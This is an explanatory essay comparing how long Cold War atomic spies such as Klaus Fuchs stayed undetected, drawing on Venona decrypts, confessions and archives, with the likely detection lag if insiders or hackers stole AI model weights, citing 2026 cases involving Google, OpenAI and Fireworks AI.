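# Detection lag in nuclear espionage and in the theft of AI model weights

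## What is detection lag, and what is being stolen?

Detection lag is the time between a theft and the victim's first reliable evidence of it. The owner of a stolen car usually finds it missing within hours, but the theft of a secret can go undetected for years because the owner still has the secret and sees no reason to look.

In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote down how an atomic bomb works and gave the pages to a courier for a foreign intelligence service. He confessed nearly five years later. An employee of an AI company who has access to the files that hold its best model could copy them to a computer that the company does not control. Both would be insiders, people who misuse access that an organisation has granted them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, counts insiders among the most significant risks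 for the theft of model weights and describes the weights as potentially worth billions.

### What a weight file gives its holder

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them more exactly as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between nodes in a neural network. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights against examples until the model produces useful outputs. The developer then stores them as files. To get an answer from the model, a computer combines the user's input with the weights, layer after layer, in a step called inference.

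Whoever holds the weights also needs software that does this arithmetic in the right order, and enough suitable chips to keep the numbers in memory. For example, a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. With 100 gigabytes of memory per chip, the holder needs at least 20 chips, and somewhat more to process users' requests. Many companies could buy or rent the few servers this requires. The holder does not need the training data, the months of computing or the failed experiments. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief gets the model without spending that money.

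A bomb design is a set of instructions, and its recipient must still produce the plutonium, cast the explosives and make the bomb work. The closest parallel in the AI industry is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom a federal jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) recounts that Ding moved more than 1,000 files out of Google's systems, describing the chips, computer systems and networking that Google uses to train and run large models. Prosecutors said that the files let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, but he would still have had to build one. Someone who steals weights, by contrast, has a finished model and, with the chips already in place, could run it very soon after the copy is complete.

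A spy who copies nuclear secrets and a thief who copies model weights both leave the original in place. Exfiltration means moving data out of an organisation without permission, and a thief who exfiltrates weights takes a copy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) uses the phrase "unauthorized copy of the model weights". The original stays unchanged on the company's servers and the service keeps running, so customers notice nothing. A laboratory can discover a loss of plutonium by weighing what remains, but an inventory cannot reveal that someone has copied a drawing or a file. The victim has to find evidence of the copying itself, such as a transfer log or the thief's own messages, or evidence that somebody is using the copy.

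### Four intervals

To say that a spy "went undetected for seven years" can run several different delays together. It helps to separate them:

- from the theft to the first evidence of it, which is the detection lag proper;
- from that evidence to a named suspect;
- from a named suspect to legal action, such as an arrest;
- from legal action to public knowledge.

The detection lag depends on what the victim records and checks. The time it takes to identify a suspect depends on whether the evidence points to a person, and in the nuclear cases it often did not. A decrypted Soviet cable could establish that secrets had leaked but give only a cover name for the source. Prosecutors then need evidence that they are able and willing to show in court. A government may also have its own reasons to avoid publicity. The United States kept Venona, the programme that decrypted the Soviet cables, officially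 secret until 1995.

Attribution, which begins in the second interval, means establishing who carried out a theft and for whom. The two answers can come at different times. Google learned who was responsible in December 2023, when it received an alert about Ding's uploads and an internal investigator confronted him, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. He resigned on 26 December. Google officials did not learn until three days later that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company, according to the indictment as reported in ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*.

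A second case from the industry was discovered much faster. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room on or about 28 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September in a USB port behind a television. On 5 October, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, company security opened a bag he had left unattended and found his identity card beside a similar device. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and the complaint became public on 13 October. He has been charged but not convicted.

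| Interval | Google documents (Ding) | OpenAI recording device (alleged) |
|---|---|---|
| Act to first evidence | 7 to 19 months | about 2 days |
| First evidence to named suspect | almost none: the alert concerned Ding's own uploads | at most 5 days |
| Named suspect to arrest | about 3 months | at least 4 days |
| Arrest to public knowledge | same day | 4 days |

Neither man is accused of taking weights, and OpenAI said it had no indication that its former engineer had done so. The two-day lag is also a poor guide to how long the theft of a weight file would go undetected, because a recorder is a physical object that anyone who looks behind the television can see.

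### Where the clock starts and stops

Ding's detection lag is given as a range of 7 to 19 months because he uploaded files for about a year, from May 2022 to May 2023, not because records are missing. The alert came in December 2023, 19 months after the first upload and 7 months after the last.

The victim would most like to know how long ago the most damaging item left, which neither measure quite captures. Suppose a spy passes his first paper in January of year 1, the decisive design in January of year 4 and a last, trivial paper in January of year 7. Investigators get their first evidence in January of year 8. The lag is seven years counted from the first paper, four from the decisive design and one from the last paper. Critics of the security service will quote a lag seven times as long as the one its defenders quote.

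The middle figure is the fairest for a comparison with model weights, because a weight file is itself the decisive item and an insider may copy it in a single session. If the insider takes the file out in small pieces over several weeks, it is less obvious when the lag begins. It is sensible to count from the day he has enough pieces to run the model, though the company could catch him before then.

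The end point of the lag also needs careful definition, because a company can discover a break-in before it has evidence that weights were taken. Fireworks AI, a company that runs openly available models for other businesses, discovered on 6 October 2026 that an outsider was using its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company's first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November the company announced that the attacker had reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" in a limited set of accounts. It publicly connected the intrusion with weights 34 days after discovering it. Investigators may have made the connection earlier, so 34 days is an upper limit for this step, and it excludes any time the attacker spent inside before 6 October.

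### Useful life

Whether a detection lag is long or short depends on the stolen secret's useful life, the period in which it still gives its holder a particular advantage. If *L* is the detection lag and *U* the useful life, both counted from the theft, the victim has at most *U* − *L* after discovery to limit that advantage, and no time if *L* is as long as *U* or longer. A four-year lag is tolerable for a secret that stays useful for twenty years, but leaves no time to respond if the secret is useful for only one.

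With a bomb design, the advantage over working alone lasts until the recipient's own scientists would have reached the same point unaided. Historians can only estimate that date, because it is counterfactual. The same test applies to model weights, but it is easier to observe when anyone can download an equally capable model for free. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the leading closed models, whose weights are kept private, were by current estimates less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. A model stolen on its release day therefore gives the thief, roughly, at most twelve months of advantage over the general public. If the theft comes six months after release, about six months remain. An insider who copies a model before release also gains the time until its release.

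The choice of starting date can determine whether detection came in time. Ding's two figures illustrate this when compared with those twelve months, although he took documents, whose useful life may be quite different. With a lag of 19 months, the advantage would have run out more than half a year before anyone noticed, whereas a lag of 7 months would still have left the victim five months to act.

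The twelve-month figure may be too short, because it rests on general benchmarks and a stolen model could stay ahead for longer at one valuable task, such as finding flaws in software. A competent thief would also study the model and build on it, carrying part of the advantage into later models. The harm can continue after the advantage is gone, because an old model still runs, just as an old bomb design still yields a bomb. Bengio and colleagues warn that whoever steals closed weights could remove the safeguards, and without them even an outdated model may be dangerous.

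### The evidence on each side

The nuclear thefts happened. Decrypted cables, confessions and court records document them, and for many of them historians can date both the disclosure and the discovery. For model weights there is no comparable set of cases. Bengio and colleagues state that, as of December 2025, there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". (Weights that somebody leaks and posts online raise a different problem, because the posting gives the leak away.)

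The Fireworks breach is the closest thing to an exception since then. The company links the early-October intrusion to financially motivated criminals from outside. The weights were incomplete and were stored in customers' accounts at a hosting company. Press accounts disagree about which of Fireworks' two October breaches exposed them. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, ties the "incomplete models" to the early-October intrusion, while the Russian business outlet Инк lists model weights among the data from a separate attack on 24 October. On either account, a company has confirmed that criminals reached some weights, but this falls well short of a confirmed theft of a working model from one of the leading developers. No such theft appears to have come to light by early December 2026. The standfirst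 of the Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (4 December 2026) concerns reviews that found the laboratories' protection insufficient against sophisticated attacks aimed at weights, which makes a theft more likely but is not evidence that one has occurred.

The comparison is therefore between a historical record and a largely hypothetical event. We can measure detection lags in nuclear espionage from past cases, even if the starting point is disputed. For stolen weights, the lag has to be estimated from related cases such as Ding's, from technical tests, or from calculations based on stated assumptions.

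The empty list doesn't prove that nobody has stolen a leading model, because a long detection lag would also leave it empty. If thefts of weights took five years to detect, then at the end of 2026 victims would still not know about any theft since the start of 2022. The empty list is better evidence that nobody has stolen a model and sold it or put it online than that no intelligence service has stolen one and run it secretly on its own machines.

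## How did Venona and confessions expose the atomic spies?

Soviet intelligence officers reported on Klaus Fuchs by telegram, and a mistake at a Soviet printing centre in 1942 let American analysts read some of those telegrams years later. The decrypted telegrams identified Fuchs, but the British and American governments would not show them to a court, so they needed a confession to convict him. His confession then led the FBI to people whom the telegrams alone had not yet identified.

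### Reading the stored cables

During the war the Soviet Union had no international communications network of its own, so its missions in the United States sent their cables through commercial companies such as Western Union. According to Hatch (2022) in *VENONA*, censorship law required two copies of every international telegram, and the censors forwarded one copy of each encrypted telegram to the Army's codebreakers. The Army had been storing Soviet cables since 1939. NSA, the American signals agency that later took over the programme, dates the first attempt to study them to 1 February 1943, when Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher until a few weeks before, began work at Arlington Hall, the codebreakers' headquarters in Virginia. Carter Clarke, the colonel who ordered the work, seemed worried that Moscow might make a separate peace with Berlin, according to *Venona*, an official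 history by Benson and Warner (1996). Nobody had asked Grabeel to look for spies.

Grabeel and her colleagues spent months sorting the cables and found five separate systems. More than half of the cables concerned trade, mostly American war supplies. The analysts did not know until 1946 that one of the other systems belonged to the Soviet foreign intelligence service, which historians call by its later name, the KGB.

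Soviet clerks encrypted messages in two steps. They first replaced each word or common phrase with a four-digit number from a codebook. They then added random digits from a page of a one-time pad. Only the sender and the recipient were supposed to have copies of the pad. If each page is used only once, the message is unbreakable even to someone with the codebook, because suitable random digits could turn any text into the same string of numbers.

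In early 1942, for reasons that remain unknown, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pad pages and bound them into different pads. Two clerks in unconnected offices could then add the same digits to different messages. Suppose, for example, that a KGB clerk encodes a word as 4721 and adds the pad digits 8356. He adds digit by digit and drops the tens, which gives 2077. A trade clerk with the duplicate page encodes a word as 1135, adds the same 8356 and sends 9481. If an analyst subtracts the second result from the first in the same way, the pad digits cancel out and he gets 3696, the difference between 4721 and 1135. If he then guesses that the trade message contains the common word 1135 there, he obtains 4721 for the KGB message. He can test the guess by checking whether the numbers it yields recur elsewhere.

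Lieutenant Richard Hallock found evidence of duplicate pad pages in the trade cables in the autumn of 1943. In November 1944 Cecil Phillips and his colleagues found a way to match pages between the trade and KGB systems. KGB clerks had unintentionally helped them by sending the pad's page numbers unencrypted since 1 May 1944.

Removing the random digits left the analysts with code numbers whose meaning they did not know. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, began to rebuild the codebook in the second half of 1946, inferring what each number meant from its place in the messages. He had no copy to work from. American troops had found a partly burned KGB codebook in a German castle in 1945, but it belonged to an earlier system and was no help until 1953. Late in 1946 Gardner solved the table that clerks used to spell out English names. On 20 December he read a cable sent from New York two years earlier,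 on 2 December 1944, that listed leading scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. By the spring of 1949, according to an internal history by Benson (1995), the analysts had recovered 4,144 of the codebook's values, about half the number they eventually recovered.

### From cover names to people

To find the person behind a cover name, the analysts collected every detail about that person in the cables, such as a job, a trip or a relative, and the FBI searched its files for someone who matched. Each detail ruled out candidates until, with luck, one remained. Many cover names were never matched to a person. In June 1950 Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with Gardner, listed 64 that the Bureau had positively or tentatively identified and 206 that it had not.

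Fuchs's cover name was REST until October 1944 and CHARLES afterwards. Dombey (2010), in *A review of Atomic the First War of Physics*, explains how investigators distinguished him from Rudolf Peierls, his friend and senior colleague, who was also a German-born physicist working for Britain. A cable of 15 June 1944 concerned a report received from REST, MSN-12, which Fuchs had written. A cable of 16 November 1944 reported that CHARLES had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister. Fuchs had made an official visit to Chicago late that year, while Peierls remained at Los Alamos.

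The date of the identification is slightly uncertain. Oliver Kirby of Arlington Hall gave it as 25 August 1949 in briefing notes he wrote at the end of that year, which Benson quotes. Benson and Warner give September, and Lamphere's memorandum to Gardner on Fuchs is dated 26 September. Kirby's notes are nearly contemporary and specify a day, so 25 August, four days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, is the better date for the match itself.

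### What Fuchs passed, and how he confessed

Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party as a student, fled to Britain in 1933 and joined Britain's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1941. According to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by MI5, the British domestic security service, he offered information to the Russians late that year through another German exile. But Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes a Soviet intelligence file that calls him a source since August 1941, and the catalogue of the National Archives in London gives 1942 as the year he volunteered.

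At first Fuchs passed on research from the British programme, much of it to Ursula Beurton, a Soviet military intelligence agent whom he met in Banbury. He moved to the United States in 1943 and worked in New York on separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, the subject of the MSN reports. He gave away the most important information at Los Alamos. In his statement, printed in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he described disclosing the principle behind the plutonium bomb as "the worst I have done". The bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives around the plutonium squeezed it until a chain reaction began. Moscow had details of the explosive method by 10 April 1945, when it cabled New York that information from CHARLES was "of great value". Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 to work at Harwell, the atomic research establishment, and continued to pass information, though he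 said he had begun to hold some back. His last disclosure came in February or March 1949.

MI5 could not use the cables in court, so it needed other evidence. It opened Fuchs's letters and tapped his telephone from July 1949, apparently while he and Peierls were both still suspects, but found nothing incriminating. By his own account, Fuchs had stopped passing information months before. MI5 then gave the case to William Skardon, an interrogator and former Special Branch policeman. Fuchs had told Harwell that his father was taking a university post in East Germany, which might make Fuchs a security risk. Skardon used this as a pretext for talking to him about his personal life.

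According to Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs*, a popular account, Skardon abruptly asked Fuchs on 21 December 1949 whether he had been in touch with a Soviet representative in New York. Fuchs replied, "I don't think so". Skardon had no document he could show Fuchs, who could have kept denying everything. But Fuchs already doubted what he had done, and The New York Review of Books describes him as hoping, unrealistically, that he could redeem his position by talking. He confessed to Skardon a month later.

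Histories disagree about the date of Fuchs's confession because he made it in stages. Some give 24 January 1950, when he first admitted the spying in conversation. He dictated and signed his statement at the War Office on 27 January, and gave the technical details to another official, Michael Perrin, on 30 January. The date to use is 27 January, because the signed statement gave prosecutors evidence for a court.

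Police arrested him in February. He pleaded guilty to breaking the Official Secrets Act, and the court gave him the maximum sentence of fourteen years in prison. *What's the context* (2020), an article by British government historians, dates the sentencing to 1 March 1950. According to the National Archives, the conviction rested solely on his confession, and the investigation itself "produced no evidence of his espionage".

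| Counted from | To his identification, 25 August 1949 | To his signed confession, 27 January 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| First disclosure, late 1941 | nearly 8 years | just over 8 years |
| Implosion design, by 10 April 1945 | 4 years 4 months | 4 years 9 months |
| Last disclosure, February or March 1949 | 5 to 7 months | 10 to 12 months |

The implosion figure, counted from the decisive item, is the one to compare with the copying of a weight file. The identification column slightly overstates the detection lag, because analysts must have known for a while that a scientist was leaking before anyone could name him. They broke most of the cables about REST in 1948 and 1949. American codebreakers also had a more general warning, since they knew from December 1946 that the KGB had been collecting information on the Manhattan Project's scientists, and Fuchs kept passing secrets for more than two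 years after that.

### Gold, Greenglass and the Rosenbergs

Fuchs knew his American courier only as "Raymond". The Venona cables contained the courier's cover name, GUS, and reports of his meetings with Fuchs, but not enough to find him. British interrogators learned from Fuchs that Raymond had some background in chemistry. In interviews quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, Lamphere recalled that New York had at least fifty thousand chemists and that the physical description seemed to fit about two million American men. He flew to London and showed Fuchs photographs of one suspect, a chemist named Harry Gold. Fuchs recognised him on 22 May 1950, and the FBI arrested Gold in Philadelphia the same day.

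Since February 1950 Lamphere had suspected that an agent with the cover name CALIBRE was an enlisted soldier at Los Alamos. Gold then confessed and described a soldier there who had given him information. His description and further work on the cables led to David Greenglass, an Army machinist. Greenglass confessed on 15 June and implicated his brother-in-law, an engineer named Julius Rosenberg.

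Gardner had come across Rosenberg three years earlier without knowing who he was. His report of summer 1947 discussed an agent called ANTENNA, later LIBERAL, whose wife was named Ethel, was 29 and had been married for five years. Hatch credits the decrypts with eventually supplying enough personal detail to identify the Rosenbergs, but the dates suggest that Greenglass's confession mattered more. At the end of 1949, Kirby's notes still listed Joel Barr as a possible ANTENNA. On 23 June 1950, eight days after Greenglass confessed, Lamphere's list still showed the cover name as unidentified. Four days later, he reported that it probably belonged to Julius Rosenberg. (Gardner and Kirby told Benson decades afterwards that Army intelligence had made the match before the FBI did.) The cables then gave the FBI private confirmation of what Greenglass had told them.

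Moscow had warning of much of this. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, was posted to Washington in autumn 1949 and regularly received Venona translations. According to Benson and Warner, he knew by late September that the Allies believed CHARLES was Fuchs, and in October Moscow began warning American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee through Mexico. Gold, Greenglass and the Rosenbergs were still in the United States when the FBI arrested them.

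American courts sentenced Gold to thirty years in prison, Greenglass to fifteen, and Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death. The government executed the Rosenbergs in 1953.

### Why it took so long

Codebreaking was the slowest part. More than five years passed between the cable about MSN-12 and the identification of its author. The difficulty of the cipher explains much of the delay, but priorities mattered too. Benson thinks that promising breaks into Soviet military ciphers in 1945 made Arlington Hall less interested in the old diplomatic cables. The analysts had a way to match KGB pad pages in November 1944, but Gardner did not begin to rebuild the codebook until the second half of 1946.

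The Army was also slow to share what it read. Clarke told the FBI's liaison officer about the decrypts in late August or early September 1947, at least eight months after Gardner read the list of scientists. Lamphere began working full-time with Gardner on 19 and 20 October 1948, which was 22 months after Gardner read the list. (Benson and Warner date Clarke's approach to 1948, but they also say Lamphere was sharing the liaison work by that spring, so the 1947 date in NSA's chronology must be right.) Arlington Hall could not circulate even a paraphrase in its ordinary reports without giving away the source. The rules about whom Gardner could tell kept changing, and at times he was told to withhold his results from the people who prepared his material.

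This secrecy slowed the codebreaking as well as the investigation. In 1948 Gardner asked the FBI for copies of Russian commercial messages from 1944 and used them to make major progress on the code. If the Army had brought in the FBI at the start of 1947, he might have had those messages a year or more earlier. It is impossible to say how much sooner he would have reached Fuchs, but it could hardly have been more than the 22 months.

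Vetting missed Fuchs more than once before the Venona cables identified him. When he joined the British programme in 1941, the scientist who wanted him argued that he would be useless unless he knew exactly what the work was for, and the authorities cleared him. After he went to Harwell, MI5 investigated him again, looking at pre-war allegations of communist activity, and found nothing incriminating. Dombey reports that in January 1947, 31 months before the cables identified Fuchs, the security services told the Home Office that they would investigate him and Peierls and open their mail.

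Coldspur, a historian's blog, describes two competing views of Fuchs, one as a master of concealment whom only Venona could have exposed and the other as a clumsy communist whom MI5 should have caught. The 1947 inquiry fits the second view better, since MI5 had singled him out without any decrypt that named him. MI5 tested its suspicion by opening his letters, which was a poor way to catch a man who handed over papers in person.

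The failure of 1941 mattered most to the loss of the implosion design, because stricter vetting that year could have kept Fuchs away from Los Alamos. Faster information sharing in 1947 and 1948 could have shortened his time at Harwell but could not have recovered the design, which had leaked in 1945. Faster codebreaking could have saved the design only if analysts had read the 1944 cables within months of transmission, when they had barely found a way into the cipher.

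### Without the pad error or the confession

If the KGB had printed only two copies of each pad page, one for the sender and one for the recipient, the cables would have remained unreadable and there would have been no Venona. Investigators would still have had their 1947 suspicions and the testimony of defectors. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk who left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa in September 1945, had revealed that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the Manhattan Project, but his information exposed the physicist Alan Nunn May, not Fuchs. Fuchs might eventually have confessed out of conscience, but he had stopped passing information before anyone accused him, and nothing would have obliged him to confess. He would probably have stayed at Harwell for years.

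Even with the error, the timing was lucky, because the cables that identified Fuchs all came from 1944. Analysts could read, at least in part, 49 per cent of the cables that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow that year, but only 15 per cent of those from 1943 and 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. As an illustration, if an identification needed two particular cables, and each was readable with the probability for its year, the chance of having both would be about 24 per cent for 1944, 2 per cent for 1943 and 0.03 per cent for 1942. Real agents often appear in more than two cables, and the readability of one cable is not independent of the next, so the true chances were different, but they were still much lower for the earlier years.

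Without Fuchs's confession, the British government would have known he was the spy but been unable to prove it. The FBI had agreed never to use the decrypts as evidence, as a condition of seeing them. Before it arrested Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, on a Venona lead in March 1949, it had to plant documents for her to steal. The same trap would probably have failed with Fuchs, because he had already stopped spying. MI5 could have had him removed from Harwell, but he would most likely have stayed out of prison, as did Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist whose real name appeared in one cable.

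The other spies would also have been harder to identify. Lamphere already had a partial description of CALIBRE, so he might have reached Greenglass by another route, and through him the Rosenbergs. Gold would have been much harder to find because nobody would have picked out his photograph.

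## How long did other atomic spies stay hidden, and whom does the record miss?

Investigators took more than four years to connect Klaus Fuchs with the implosion design he gave away, and five of the other six spies in the table below stayed hidden for longer. Each lag starts at the best available date for the spy's main atomic disclosure. The official lag ends when a security service had good grounds to suspect that person of spying, so it includes both the detection lag and the time needed to identify the spy. The public lag ends when the spy's name became widely known.

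| Spy | Main disclosure | Official identification | Legal action | Public exposure | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | Summer 1945 | September 1945 (1 to 3 months) | Ten years in prison | March 1946 (under a year) | Defector's documents |
| Klaus Fuchs | By April 1945 | August 1949 (4 years 4 months) | Fourteen years in prison | February 1950 (nearly 5 years) | Decrypted cables, then confession |
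| David Greenglass | Mid-1945 | June 1950 (5 years) | Fifteen years in prison | June 1950 (5 years) | Courier's confession, with cables |
| Theodore Hall | December 1944 | 1950 (5 to 6 years) | None | 1995 (about 50 years) | Decrypted cables |
| Oscar Seborer | 1945 to 1946 | 1955 (9 to 10 years) | None | 2019 (73 to 74 years) | Informant in the Communist Party |
| George Koval | 1944 to 1945 | Mid-1950s (about 10 years) | None | 2007 (about 62 years) | FBI inquiry, then a Russian award |
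| Melita Norwood | 1945 to 1949 | About 1966 (17 to 21 years) | None | 1999 (50 to 54 years) | MI5 inquiry, then notes from KGB files |

Hall was 19, the youngest scientist on the project, when he delivered what was probably the first atomic secret to leave Los Alamos, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. The FBI investigated him in 1950, but the public learned of his spying only when the United States released the Venona cables in 1995.

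The public learned about the three convicted spies within about five years, but about the four who were never prosecuted only after half a century or more. A trial forces a government to name the spy. Without one, officials can keep what they know secret, so a historian who relied on newspapers would badly overstate how long the security services were ignorant. Yet even the official lags, except Nunn May's, were no shorter than the twelve months or so for which a stolen AI model might keep its advantage.

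### Nunn May and the defector

Alan Nunn May was a British physicist at the wartime atomic laboratory in Montreal. In the summer of 1945 he gave tiny samples of uranium and a report on atomic research to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. On 5 September Igor Gouzenko left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa with more than a hundred documents. Some concerned a scientist with the cover name ALEK and gave enough detail for investigators to identify him as Nunn May within days.

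The documents also described ALEK's planned meeting with a Soviet contact in London. British officers watched for it in October, but Nunn May did not appear. He confessed in February 1946, police arrested him in March, and a court sentenced him in May.

Nunn May was detected this quickly because Gouzenko defected when Moscow ordered him home, not because of anything that happened at the Montreal laboratory. If Gouzenko had obeyed, the telegrams about ALEK would have stayed in the embassy's files and Nunn May might have gone undetected for years, as others did.

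### Koval, whom Russia named

George Koval was born in Iowa and moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932. The GRU recruited him there and sent him back to the United States in 1940. The US Army drafted him in 1943 under his real name, gave him technical training, and in August 1944 posted him to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the bomb. His job monitoring radiation took him all over the plant. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he disclosed information from Oak Ridge in the following months. In June 1945 the Army moved him to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, which made the polonium initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction in a plutonium bomb.

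Koval left the Army in 1946, finished a degree in New York and sailed for France in October 1948. The FBI began looking for him in 1954, while it was investigating another suspect, and its files on him ran to more than a thousand pages. It learned of his Soviet past, but according to Smithsonian magazine's *George Koval*, the interviews in the files contain no conclusions about what he had done, so his official date is the least certain in the table. However, Arnold Kramish, a scientist who had served with Koval, worked out from the FBI's pointed questions in his own interview that his friend had been a spy.

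The public knew nothing until a Russian historian described an agent with the cover name DELMAR in a 2002 book. In November 2007 President Vladimir Putin made Koval, who had died the year before, a Hero of the Russian Federation and named him as DELMAR. The Russian Defence Ministry's newspaper reported that the initiator in the first Soviet bomb followed Koval's "recipe". The newspaper had good reason to exaggerate a new national hero's role, but Koval's job at Dayton makes the claim plausible.

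### Seborer, whom the FBI could not pursue

Oscar Seborer was an Army technician who worked at Los Alamos from December 1944 until 1946. The FBI first learned that he might have been a spy in November 1954, by accident. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reconstructs the story from a few dozen pages among tens of thousands of released FBI files.

Jack Childs, an FBI informant, carried messages between the American and Canadian communist parties. In Toronto he overheard Isidore Needleman, a communist lawyer who had worked for the Soviet trade agency in New York, being asked how to spell "Seborer". Needleman was trying to find out whether Oscar Seborer and his brother Stuart, who had gone abroad in 1951, were safe in Moscow. In September 1955 Needleman told Childs that Oscar had been "in New Mexico", and a hidden FBI microphone in Needleman's office confirmed the conversation.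 That November Needleman wrote a note saying that Oscar had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the note.

By then Seborer could no longer be arrested. Security officers had doubted him earlier because of his politics. In August 1949 his commanding officer at a naval laboratory recommended his removal as a security risk, but a review board overturned the decision. He resigned from another Navy post in June 1951 and left the country a month later, when nobody suspected him of espionage. An internal FBI memorandum of 1955 said the Bureau was "not vulnerable" to criticism for the delay because the loyalty inquiries had found no hint of spying.

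The FBI also had to limit its inquiry. If agents had questioned too many of the family's acquaintances, Needleman might have guessed that Childs had talked. Childs and his brother Morris were the Bureau's best sources on the American Communist Party and its dealings with Moscow. Agents used a worried relative's old letter to the State Department as a pretext for a few interviews. Seborer died in Moscow in 2015, four years before Klehr and Haynes published his name.

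Nobody knows what Seborer passed. *The New York Times* suggested in January 2020 that he probably knew more than the other three spies at Los Alamos. Carr (2020) rejects this in *Oscar Seborer*, a paper written at the laboratory, because Seborer's groups worked on the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators and he would have known little about plutonium production or weapons physics. Carr ranks his access roughly level with Greenglass's and far below Fuchs's. Carr infers this from what Seborer was allowed to see, and a spy may see more than that, but the *Times* had no record of what Seborer passed either.

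### Norwood, whom MI5 left alone

Melita Norwood was secretary to the chairman of a British metals research association that did work for the atomic programme. Jack Straw, the Home Secretary, gave Parliament the official chronology of her case in October 1999 (Hansard, 1999). Officials vetted her in 1945 and cleared her despite concerns. They revoked the clearance in 1951, two years after her authorised access to secrets had ended. After an investigation in the 1960s, MI5 concluded that she had been a spy in the 1940s but had no evidence it could use in court.

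The Independent's *Espionage* mistakenly gives a much earlier date, stating that the British and American services knew in 1945 of a spy in Britain called TINA, apparently Norwood. That is the year of the cable that mentions TINA, and American analysts could not read any KGB cable until 1946.

In 1992 Vasili Mitrokhin, a retired KGB archivist, brought Britain notes he had secretly made from the agency's files. They confirmed the case against Norwood, whose cover name in them was HOLA. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000) describes what followed. MI5 left her alone at first to protect Mitrokhin and the leads to spies who were still active. In 1993 it decided, without consulting the government's law officers, that her age and the years that had passed made police action inappropriate. The case then "slipped out of sight" until her name turned up in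 the draft of a book based on the notes. *The Times* published her name on 11 September 1999.

She admitted what she had done and said she had no regrets. By then it was too late to prosecute her. The Attorney General had advised in March 1999 that a court would regard a trial as an abuse of process, because the authorities had known about her for so long and done nothing. Most of the half-century delay before her exposure therefore came from MI5 failing to act on what it knew, or to remember it. The director general who ran the service in 1993 could not recall being briefed on the case.

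A spy can stay hidden for a long time without doing great damage. The Independent called Norwood one of the Soviet Union's most important Cold War spies, whereas MI5 told the committee that her value to the scientists who built the Soviet bomb was "at most, marginal", saving them a few weeks. MI5 had an interest in playing down a spy it had failed to bring to court, but its technical argument is sound. Norwood's employer studied metal casings for the fuel in British reactors, but the first Soviet reactor copied the American design, and Britain did not have the details of the American casing.

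### Evidence from the receiving side

Most of the decisive evidence came from the cables, defectors, couriers and archives of the side that received the secrets. In the seven cases, no inquiry began with a laboratory noticing that something was missing. The FBI reached Koval through its inquiry into another suspect. MI5 investigated Norwood in the 1960s, more than a decade after she had lost her access, and Straw's account to Parliament does not explain what prompted the investigation.

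The laboratories had little to notice because these spies mostly passed on what their jobs allowed them to know, and they could carry it out in their heads or write it down at home. Los Alamos could not reconstruct a loss even after it was told whom to look for. When the FBI's questions about Seborer reached the laboratory in September 1956, its head of security, Ralph Carlisle Smith, replied that he did not remember the man and did not know what Seborer had been able to read. Smith also confirmed that laboratory rules let staff leave safes open during working hours if somebody with authorised access was watching.

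Investigators could find a spy quickly by watching the agent who received the secrets, if they already knew who that agent was. In 1944 American investigators saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, with Arthur Adams, whom they already knew to be a Soviet agent. The Army called Hiskey up for active duty and sent him to Alaska (Pruitt 2021, *8 Spies Who Leaked Atomic Bomb Intelligence to the Soviets*).

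The side that received the secrets can also plant false evidence. In the early 1990s former KGB officers published memoirs about an atomic spy called Perseus. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Russian intelligence invented him to draw attention away from Hall, who was still alive.

A company whose weights were stolen might likewise learn of the theft from a defector or an intercepted message, but it could not control whether or when either would turn up.

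### The spies who have no lag

A detection lag ends only when somebody detects the spy, so the table leaves out the people who stayed hidden longest. Any average taken from it is therefore too short.

Decrypted Soviet cables exposed some leaks without identifying the people behind them. In *Venona: Decoding Soviet Espionage in America* (1999), Haynes and Klehr counted 349 Americans and US residents whose covert ties to Soviet intelligence appear in the cables, nearly 200 of them under cover names that nobody had matched to a person. The unidentified people included two atomic sources, QUANTUM and FOGEL, both probably more valuable than Greenglass.

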